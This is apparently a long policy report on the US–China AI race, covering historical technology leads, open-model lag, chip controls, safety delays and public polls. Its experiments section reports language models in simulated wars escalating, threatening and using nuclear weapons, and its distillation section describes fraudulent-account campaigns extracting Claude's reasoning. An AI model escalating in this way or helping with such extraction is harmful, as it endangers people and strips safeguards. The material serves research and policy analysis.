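Nobody has measured W, C or the extra risk from racing, so a government cannot use the thresholds to decide what to do. They are still useful for identifying the assumptions behind a disagreement about racing. Someone who wants to race even if the rival would pause has to believe that defeat would be close to total, that racing adds little risk, or that a catastrophe would not be much worse than defeat. An official who says only that China is close behind has not argued for any of these beliefs.

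Most of the models also end when somebody wins. Roussel and colleagues admit that a loser might still build its own superintelligence. W would then overstate the winner's advantage, and the world would risk losing control a second time.

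## How long leads last, and what safety has cost in time

The size of a lead and the delay caused by caution are assumptions in the race models. History and recent measurements offer some evidence about both.

### The atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945. The Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, ending the American monopoly after just over four years. In July 1949, the CIA still thought the first Soviet test would most likely come in mid-1953. Spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, had given Soviet designers a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, which the first Soviet bomb closely copied. The Soviet Union still needed years to mine uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium.

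The lead in hydrogen bombs was shorter, though its length depends on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. The United States exploded the first full-scale device on 1 November 1952. Nine months later, on 12 August 1953, the Soviet Union tested a much weaker bomb that got part of its energy from fusion. It did not test one built on the same principle as the American device until 22 November 1955, three years after the American test. But the 1952 device was the size of a building, too large for any aircraft to carry. The United States tested a more practical design in March 1954, and measured from that test, the Soviet Union was less than two years behind.

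Even a short monopoly can matter a lot. The United States dropped two of its first bombs on Japan, which surrendered within days. But the monopoly did not deter the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in June 1948, when the United States had about fifty bombs. American leaders also did not use their four years of monopoly to stop the Soviet programme, because doing so would probably have meant war.

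Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, base their critique of the race metaphor on this kind of case. Unlike the race to the Moon, a military competition has no finish line, because the country that comes second keeps working. They see only three ways to make a victory permanent: conquer the rival, destroy its ability to do AI research and then watch it indefinitely, or threaten annihilation until it submits. They want officials who mean any of these by "winning" to tell the public. They go too far in calling the rewards of a temporary lead minimal, as the war with Japan shows, but such a lead does not settle the competition.

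### The German bomb and the missile gap

The Manhattan Project began largely out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In November 1944, American investigators following the Allied armies found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was not close to having a bomb. The project continued, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left it soon afterwards. Germany surrendered two months before the first American test, but by then the government had other reasons to finish the bomb, above all the war with Japan.

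After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American officials and politicians predicted that the Soviets would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, far more than the United States. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. In September 1961, American intelligence used satellite photographs to cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, and the true number was probably four. The United States was ahead, but it still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more than a thousand long-range missiles of its own.

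Governments also underestimate rivals, as the CIA did in 1949 when it thought the Soviet bomb was years away, so an official can't assume that a feared rival is harmless. But the missile gap suggests that better information can be worth more than extra speed, since about a year of satellite photographs settled a question that had driven policy since Sputnik.

### Leads that lasted for decades

Some technological leads have lasted much longer. The United States had a stealth aircraft in service in 1983, and China's first entered service in 2017, even though the theory was never an American secret. In 1962 the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published a way to calculate how edges scatter radio waves. American engineers used it to design aircraft that radar could barely detect, but the Soviet Union did not build such aircraft.

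Arbel and Tokson treat stealth as one of the two strongest counterexamples to their argument that knowledge leaks. The other is extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the smallest features on advanced chips. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines. Arbel and Tokson attribute the lead in both industries to factories, enormous investment and tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing the work and cannot easily write down. AI advances, by contrast, spread through published papers, online access to models and researchers who change jobs.

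Some parts of a lead in AI are easier to copy than others. A trained model is a file that a thief can copy, but the data centre that trained it is full of chips that few companies can make. Similarly, the design of the atomic bomb leaked, but the factories took years to build. A lead in AI should last longer where it depends on chips and electricity than where it depends on an algorithm.

These few well-known cases are not a random sample, so they cannot show how long a typical lead lasts. The atomic monopoly is famous partly because it ended so visibly, and Arbel and Tokson picked stealth and lithography as exceptions. Unlike these technologies, AI can now help design its own successor.

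### Being first and adopting widely

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that being first with a general-purpose technology matters as much as people think. He compares three industrial revolutions and finds that the country that spread the new technology through its whole economy gained the most, and that this spread usually took decades. Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States had more mechanical engineers to bring machine tools and interchangeable parts into many industries, and it became the leading economic power. A century later Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, while American businesses made wider use of computers.

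Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) makes the related point that electricity took decades to raise productivity measurably. It also suggests that the race metaphor persists because the leading AI companies are in a close to zero-sum fight for customers, which makes it tempting to describe their countries in the same way.

If Ding is right, China could match the best American models and still gain more or less power from them than the United States does, depending on how well its factories, offices and armed forces use them. Defenders of speed can reply that AI will spread faster than machine tools did, because people can reach it through devices they already own. An AI capable enough to redesign factories and train their staff might shorten the delay further. Ding's three cases cannot rule that out, but they are reason to place the burden of proof on anyone who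 assumes that a few months' lead in models will become a lead in power.

### How AI capabilities spread

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, and said little about how it worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach. Arbel and Tokson argue that the release of o1 gave away the most valuable information, which was that the approach worked on a large scale. Researchers had long suspected that giving a model more time to compute its answer would help, and competitors could now invest in the idea without fearing that it would fail. Meta, in turn, reportedly set up teams of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had built R1.

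Distillation lets a rival copy more than the idea behind a model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns in which three Chinese companies had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produced training material for a reasoning model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

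In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) and described distillation as the core of their development strategy. That month, Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges with Claude to Alibaba alone, according to *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary by the aggregator ClawBeat.

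These accounts come from a competitor of the accused companies and from the government of a rival state. They are good evidence that the campaigns took place, but weaker evidence of how much the campaigns mattered. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. Just Security draws the modest conclusion that China's apparent efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone.

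Distillation also works only if the rival can query the model. If a government kept its most powerful system secret, a rival would have to steal it or develop its own. Evidence from commercial models may therefore understate how long a secret military lead could last. For models on sale, though, an earlier release gives rivals earlier access. Anthropic warns that distilled copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so any dangerous ability can spread without them.

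### The gap in late 2026

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* relies on measurements from early 2025, which are now out of date. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous models' answers, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3 per cent in January 2024 and by 1.7 per cent in February 2025. The later figure dates from the weeks after R1's release, and *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds that open-weight models came closest to the leaders at about that time. Easy tests also exaggerate convergence. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the American lead fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 during 2024, but two models that answer nearly every question correctly can still differ on harder work.

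*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. It takes an open-weight model's score on the Progress Index, compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and finds the first date on which a publicly available closed model scored as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and by then its successor led with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

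Other measures give longer lags. Using its own index, Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026, up from its earlier figure of three. The table shows how much the estimated lag depends on the test and the date.

| Open-weight models compared with the closed frontier | Lag |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 at its release (Raschka) | 130 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro at the release of its weights, 4 November 2026 (Raschka) | 64 days |
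| Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
| Average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8–10 months |

Private benchmarks may be the better guide, because developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen. The date of the comparison also matters, because a follower is closest on the day it releases a model and then falls behind until its next release. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the model scored 55 on a separate Artificial Analysis index when it appeared in October, three points below the leader. By early December it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Some of that change may be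 due to differences in the tests between versions of the index.

The gap between open and closed models is also only a rough guide to the gap between China and the United States. Chinese companies have closed models too, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

A short lag can also persist for years. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. This kind of lead is valuable, but it does not end the race, because each new ability gives the leader an advantage for only a few months before it needs another.

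Arbel and Tokson accept that AI systems able to improve themselves are the best case for a lasting lead, but they expect rivals to catch up because hardware and electricity will limit progress. Amodei wrote in September that AI was already speeding up its own development, but public data do not yet show the leaders pulling away. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release, and the later Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. But two releases from one company are weak evidence, and a leader's gains from self-improvement would appear first in models that outsiders cannot test.

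The choice of measure matters for safety because a lead of 93 days would not cover the six-month stop that Aschenbrenner thought developers might need, but one of eight to ten months would.

### Chip controls

The United States hopes to lengthen its lead by keeping advanced chips out of China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that this has not worked well. America had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China, and in 2024 it attracted $109 billion in private AI investment compared with China's $9.3 billion, yet the performance gap shrank. DeepSeek reported spending only about $6 million to train its breakthrough model, against roughly $100 million for American competitors, although its full development costs were probably much higher. The chip shortage may even have pushed Chinese developers towards more efficient methods.

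Anthropic, however, argues that if Chinese models improved partly by copying American ones, their progress is poor evidence that engineers can work around the controls. It adds that large-scale distillation also needs advanced chips, so a shortage would slow both copying and independent training. Anthropic benefits from controls on its Chinese competitors, but the argument is plausible because a developer that has collected millions of answers still needs computing power to train on them.

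Until recently, Chinese companies could use restricted chips without importing them by renting time in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. *The Business Times*, citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

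That would widen the gap considerably, since a follower loses ground between releases. The rule is too recent to have affected existing measurements, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights two weeks before it took effect. If the controls work, they will strengthen the case for staying ahead but weaken the case for rushing, because the leader will gain months without skipping safety work.

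### Submarine safety after the Thresher

The US Navy accepted delay for safety during an arms race. On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank during a test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. Investigators thought a pipe joint had probably failed and let in seawater. By the end of the year the Navy had created the SUBSAFE programme, which covers the parts that keep water out and bring a flooding submarine back to the surface. Builders must prove with records and tests that each of these parts meets its specification, and auditors check the evidence before the Navy certifies the vessel.

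The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. It has lost one since, the *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 with 99 people on board and was not SUBSAFE-certified.

The programme reportedly lengthened full overhauls from about nine months to as much as three years. Under pressure to keep submarines at sea, the Navy gave the *Scorpion* a much shorter overhaul in 1967. Nobody has established why it later sank, so a full overhaul might not have saved it. The wider build-up continued despite the delays, and the Navy commissioned about thirty ballistic missile submarines in the four years after the *Thresher* was lost. When Soviet submarines became much quieter in the 1980s, Western officials blamed spying and illegal sales of machine tools, not American safety checks.

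AI developers could copy the navy's demand for evidence and independent audits more easily than its timetable. A submarine serves for about thirty years, so two extra years in the shipyard are a small part of its life, while a leading AI model may be out of date within months. Naval engineers also understood how pipes and welds fail, whereas AI researchers often cannot explain why a model misbehaves. And a navy with dozens of submarines can overhaul one while the others stay at sea.

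### Nuclear risk thresholds

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that the United States set firm limits on acceptable risk even during the nuclear arms race. Their main example is Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped to found risk analysis. They quote his proposed upper limit for nuclear power, a risk of death of 10⁻⁴ per person per year (100 deaths per million people), and his design target of 10⁻⁸, which he gave as 0.1 deaths per million.

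The two versions of the target do not agree, because a risk of 10⁻⁸ means 0.01 deaths a year per million people, while 0.1 deaths would be a risk of 10⁻⁷. The mismatch is in the abstract of Starr's *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (1981), and Khlaaf and Myers West copied the figures correctly. Starr probably meant 10⁻⁸, because *An Evaluation of Alternative Safety Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (Solomon and Nelson, 1982) gives that figure and describes his limit and target as a factor of 10,000 apart. In a town of 100,000 people, his upper limit would allow ten deaths a year and his target one death in a thousand years.

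His proposal is weak evidence about the arms race because it concerned civilian power stations and he made it two years after the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Before 1975, no method existed for calculating the overall risk from an American reactor, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. Regulators relied on cautious assumptions and engineering judgement instead.

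Experts did not agree on Starr's figures either. Solomon and Nelson compared about 90 proposed criteria and found little consensus. The highest proposed limit on the rate of core melts was 9,000 times the lowest, and some proposals would have made existing reactors unacceptable. The NRC's advisers called for numerical goals in 1979, and the agency adopted its final policy in 1986. Reactors kept running while the threshold was being agreed, so those seven years should not be counted as time the industry lost to safety.

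Starr expected reactor owners to prevent many accidents out of self-interest, because a wrecked reactor is a huge financial loss. But he wanted the government to require remote sites and containment buildings, which protect the public more than the plant. The AI companies that now promise to police themselves likewise have strong reasons to prevent faults that lose them customers, and weaker ones to prevent harm to people who never use their products.

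Khlaaf and Myers West have a better example in nuclear weapons. In 1968 the Pentagon limited the chance of a weapon exploding by accident to one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions, and to one in a million if the weapon was in an accident such as a crash. The United States set these strict thresholds during an arms race, but only after it had built most of its arsenal, and older weapons that didn't meet them stayed in service for years.

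No accident has ever caused a nuclear explosion, but that is partly luck. In January 1961 a bomber broke apart over North Carolina, and one of its two hydrogen bombs went through most of the steps needed to explode. Later analysis found that a single switch had prevented it. A defender of speed could cite the record as a success for building first and improving safety later, but if that bomb had exploded, people would cite the same policy as a warning.

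### Whether regulation slows innovation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri collects evidence from other industries that regulation causes less delay than its opponents claim. The median American review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months before 1992 to about 9.9 months in recent years, after Congress let the regulator charge companies fees and set deadlines. In Britain, financial firms that tested products under supervision in a "regulatory sandbox" got authorization 40 per cent faster than usual. A review of environmental rules found that their effects on competitiveness were generally small.

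These results show that a regulator with enough staff and clear deadlines can work much faster than one without them, but not that regulation causes no delay. The British figure compares a quick procedure with a slow one, and the firms that entered the sandbox may already have been stronger than average. The American drug review still takes more than three times as long as the 93-day gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and the model it matched, and the review follows years of clinical trials. Studies of environmental rules mostly measure costs and productivity over years, so they are of little use for estimating the delay to a single product.

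Abiri also describes a clear failure, the Dodd-Frank Act, which the United States passed after the 2008 financial crisis. It cost banks more than $50 billion a year. About 90 per cent of small banks reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering certain loans. The law was aimed at large banks, but small ones bore a disproportionate share of the burden. In Paris, Vance made the same complaint about European privacy rules.

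The most direct evidence on AI comes from China. Baidu waited about six months to release its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, while regulators completed a security assessment. Abiri uses the case to show that Chinese companies do not race without rules, but it also shows that a review can take twice as long as the present gap. Later reviews were faster. Eleven companies had approval within three weeks of the rules taking effect in August 2023, and most leading models were approved within weeks once officials had standardized the paperwork. OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 also lasted about two weeks or less.

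While evaluators test a finished model, its developers can often keep training the next one. Delaying a release by six weeks for testing may therefore cost the company six weeks of sales but shorten its technical lead by much less than six weeks. A pause in training shortens the lead more, because it also delays the next model.

If a country's rival also faces delays, a safety precaution shortens the country's lead only by the difference. Chinese developers need official approval before they offer a chatbot to the public. If an American company spends six weeks on safety tests while its Chinese competitor spends four weeks waiting for approval, the American lead shrinks by two weeks.

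## What experiments and surveys show about racing and public priorities

The race models describe how rational players would behave. Experimenters have observed people and language models in small artificial races and crises, and pollsters have asked the public how much speed it would give up for safety.

### A race between pairs of people

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired people online and asked each to run a company in a race for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. The unsafe choice also paid more points at once, whatever the rival did:

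| A player's choice | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Every game lasted at least five rounds. The game had a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so players never knew which round would be the last. The expected length was nine rounds.

The player who had gone further won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split it. A winner then risked losing everything earned in the game. The chance of this happening was the winner's share of unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had made the unsafe choice in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of ending with nothing. A loser faced no such risk and kept the small payments from each round.

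Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished. They chose the unsafe option 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, but they were not. The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, after the first results surprised them. A separate test of each person's taste for gambling did not predict unsafe choices.

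In the 90 per cent group, a winner who chose unsafe at the average rate had about a 50 per cent chance of losing everything. Over nine rounds, two players would expect 59 points each if both always chose safe, and fewer than 7 each if both always chose unsafe. But a player who chose unsafe just once would beat an always-safe rival by half a step and take the whole prize, with a 10 per cent risk of losing everything. That player would expect about 99 points, so each player had a strong reason to be slightly less safe than the other.

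The paper's title refers to a finding that players who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often, but the evidence for it is thin. The effect appeared only when both players had just chosen the safe option, and it was no longer statistically significant when the analysis left out each player's first choice. Among players who had just chosen the unsafe option, those in the lead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again.

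Players also tended to copy their rivals. Players who had just chosen safe had about 80 per cent higher odds of switching to unsafe if their rival had just chosen unsafe. In a different analysis, which accounted for some pairs taking more risks than others throughout, the increase was about a third and fell just short of statistical significance. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their predictions had failed, so they need to be confirmed in a new experiment. If the copying is real, it gives some support to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's claim that racing makes a rival more likely to race.

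### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared 340 people with seven language models that played the game against copies of themselves, with 60 players per model. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56 per cent of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 5 chose it 33 per cent of the time.

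In their subtitle, Pham and colleagues describe the models as having "extreme policies", meaning strategies that a model follows with few exceptions. They sorted players into four types by their behaviour. Among people, 39 per cent were cautious starters, and half either started aggressively or matched their rival's behaviour. GPT-5-nano was a cautious starter 99 per cent of the time, while the three Gemini models almost never were. GPT-5.4-nano was the only model that showed all four types, as people did.

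Most of the models for which Pham and colleagues give rates at each level of risk also responded to the maximum risk differently from people:

| Share of unsafe choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
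| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply to the level of risk, choosing unsafe almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. This policy is extreme but sensible. At a maximum risk of 10 per cent, two players who always choose unsafe expect 61 points each, slightly more than the 59 they would get by always choosing safe. At 60 per cent, two players who always choose unsafe expect only 27 each. People hardly adjusted their choices to the risk, and lost points as a result.

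How often models choose the unsafe option depends heavily on their instructions. When Pham and colleagues told models how much the head of their company liked risk, the rate of unsafe choices was 50 to 98 percentage points higher at the highest setting than at the lowest. The rate is therefore a poor measure of any settled attitude to safety. Adding competitors had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16 per cent of the time with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five.

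A model can also play plausibly without following the game. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that is not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37 per cent of the time. The seven were not given this test. Several of them are small, cheap models, so their results may be a poor guide to how the strongest models behave.

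### Language models in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested how five language models of the time would run countries. In each simulation, one model governed eight invented countries for 14 days, starting from peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated early on and built up their forces, even when the simulation started from peace.

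GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched a nuclear attack, and for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 such attacks made up 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of actions. For a version of GPT-4 without safety training, they made up about 7 per cent of actions, once with the explanation "We have it! Let's use it." The difference suggests that training which makes a model safer for customers also affects how it acts in a war.

That experiment had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have done better. For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, a scenario of a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, and had three OpenAI models simulate teams in the same crisis. The more capable models acted less like the experts. Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o chose 9.

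The models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let an AI weapon pick targets. The simulated discussions were surprisingly harmonious. Describing all the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change what a team did.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers. The seven scenarios included a threatened alliance, a contest over resources and fear of a first strike. Each turn, a model announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

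At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, a model threatened strategic strikes, the kind that destroy cities. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it in one, and in the other two GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step that the simulation's random accidents turned into full war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

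GPT-5.2 played very differently in games with a deadline. In games without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against the other models. When the scenario set a final turn, it used them every time and won three-quarters of its games. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne cannot separate their effect from that of the scenarios. But the result fits a general worry about races, that a player who is cautious while time seems plentiful may stop being cautious when facing defeat by a known date.

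Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much less nuclear use. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to choose among fixed options in 151 scenarios, varying the country in the lead role and repeating each question five times. In the crisis scenarios, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers but threatened to use them in 8 to 22 per cent.

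Part of the gap between the two studies comes from how they counted. Payne counted games in which nuclear weapons were used at least once, and an average game had about 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include it. The rest of the gap probably comes from how the tests were set up. Payne's models played against an opponent over many turns, with a winner at the end, and some were told that their opportunity might not come again. Jensen and colleagues' models gave advice once and were not shown what followed.

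Small changes also altered the models' advice. In otherwise identical crises, they chose a nuclear threat or attack in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. When they were asked the same crisis question five times, all five answers matched only 43 per cent of the time. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a test in which a model decides the last round of a dispute and only the language of the prompt varies. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English, according to Jensen and colleagues.

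Two of the eight models refused to cooperate on arms control about 70 per cent of the time. But when Jensen and colleagues let the models reject the listed options in a smaller sample, 14 of 24 answers on arms control rejected them and proposed cooperation with conditions. The original yes-or-no choice had excluded this answer, which most real negotiators would give.

### What the games leave out

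None of these experiments shows how governments behave. Players in the race game could earn a bonus of at most £5, and they could not talk to their rival, inspect its work or sign an agreement. A setback hurt only the winner, whereas a loss of control over advanced AI could hurt both sides. The strategic priority argument also depends on the fear that losing would be terrible, but a loser in the game only missed a prize.

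Government decisions also involve ministers, officers, courts and allies, any of whom can object or cause delay. Payne notes that the recorded meetings of President Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban missile crisis ran to 43 hours. The models in these simulations decided each turn after a few paragraphs of reasoning. They don't suffer the consequences of a war, and they learned about crises from written accounts. Rivera and colleagues suspect that the models escalate partly because scholars write more about how conflicts grow than about how leaders calm them.

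The crisis simulations are better evidence about the models themselves, which matters because the Pentagon now runs commercial models on classified networks. A model that changes its recommendation when someone repeats the question is an unreliable adviser, whatever governments would have done without it. The race game shows that people can end up in a race that leaves both sides worse off, even when only a few pounds are at stake.

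### Polls that ask only about safety

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence could be developed safely. The institute's poll of 2,000 American adults that autumn found that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be built. Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work for the institute, interpret this result as broad support for a moratorium.

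The result shows that few Americans want superintelligence regardless of the risk. But the question included no drawbacks to delay. Someone who expects proof of safety within a year could give the same answer as someone who wants a permanent ban, and neither had to consider what China would do in the meantime.

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 adults in August 2025, 48 per cent said the government should never use AI to choose the target of a military strike, and 24 per cent said it should be allowed to. Respondents were not asked to suppose that an enemy was already doing this, which is the situation that people who argue for speed have in mind.

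Even the choice of answers a poll offers can affect its results. In 2023, about 60 per cent of Americans in YouGov's polls supported a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Rethink Priorities, a research group, asked about the same pause that spring but let people say they were neutral. It found 51 per cent in support, 25 per cent opposed and 20 per cent neutral. Some of the support in YouGov's polls evidently came from people who had no firm view.

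### Polls that name a price

Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025 for the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded to continue the work of the 2021 commission. It asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules, 9 per cent chose speed and the rest were unsure. Support for the rules was high in both parties, at 79 per cent of Republicans and 88 per cent of Democrats.

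This is stronger evidence than the superintelligence poll, because people accepted a trade-off and the sponsor has long argued that the United States must compete. In the same survey, 79 per cent said it was important for the country to have more advanced AI than others, so at least 59 per cent must have wanted both the lead and the rules. That is close to the 2021 commission's position and far from the view that safety should come later.

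But "more slowly" is a mild drawback. It could mean a delay of two weeks or ten years, and a country can slow down without losing its lead. Mentioning "data security" also makes the cautious option more attractive, because people who have never thought about loss of control still don't want their data stolen. Respondents might have answered differently if they had had to choose between safety rules and staying ahead of China.

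In June 2024, YouGov came closer to that choice in a poll of about 1,000 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation. Three-quarters of both Republicans and Democrats preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible "to be the first country to get extremely powerful AI". However, the question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so a voter worried about China could have picked either answer.

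In another question from that poll, which named China, 23 per cent of respondents wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible to get a decisive advantage over China, while 50 per cent wanted the United States to use its lead to stop any country from building a dangerously powerful system. The cautious option again assumed that the United States was ahead and could enforce limits on others. Respondents did not have to choose between a Chinese victory and a higher risk of catastrophe, which is the choice the country faces according to the strategic priority argument.

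A fairer question would include how long the delay would last, how much it would raise the chance that China led, and how much it would lower the chance of disaster. Nobody knows those numbers, but a pollster could vary them to find out where people change their minds. The results would give a rough measure of how bad the public thinks losing the race would be compared with a disaster, which researchers have to assume when they model the race.

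All of these polls also predate the AI incidents of 2026, so opinion may since have moved.

### What AI researchers expect

The survey behind Roussel and colleagues' 15 per cent risk shows that experts are sensitive to wording too. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, giving different groups different versions of a question about extinction. The median answer was 5 per cent for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 10 per cent for the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI.

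The second outcome is only one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Mentioning a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. Only about 15 per cent of those invited replied, and people with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

The researchers' concern about catastrophe did not lead them to agree on slowing down. About 35 per cent wanted AI to progress more slowly, 27 per cent liked the speed at the time and 38 per cent wanted it to go faster. Yet about 70 per cent wanted safety research to have higher priority. Defenders of speed can fairly cite these answers against the claim that experts want a pause, though the answers date from before AI was doing much of its own research.

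The forecasts are still the judgement of people who know how the systems work, and a 5 or 10 per cent risk of an outcome that would kill or disempower everyone is very high. But a researcher who gives 10 per cent might think a slower, more careful programme would reduce the risk to 9 per cent or to 1 per cent, and only the larger reduction would be a strong reason to slow down.

### What opinion can settle

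The public has a better claim than generals or company heads to judge whether losing to China would be worse than the added risk of catastrophe, because the public would bear most of the harm either way. If four out of five Americans would accept slower progress to keep safety rules, an official who abandons those rules on their behalf needs a reason that the public has overlooked.

The official could point out that most people have no special knowledge of whether AI would defeat nuclear deterrence, how far behind China is or how long a stolen model stays useful. A large majority could be wrong about all of these questions, and AI researchers have little more training in them than anyone else. A public that prefers caution might change its mind if it learned that the first country to build superintelligence would rule the rest.

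The polls also covered only Americans. The danger from a reckless race would extend to Chinese citizens and to people in countries that have no part in it, and an American majority cannot accept that risk on their behalf.

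## How military and civilian AI share models, weaknesses and rules

Critics argue that when a government lowers its safety standards for military AI, the extra risk isn't limited to its armed forces. They say risk passes between military and civilian AI because the two share models, flaws, abilities and safety standards. They add that rivals struggle to tell the two apart, and that AI's military value leads to restrictions on civilian research. The evidence is much stronger for some of these links than for others.

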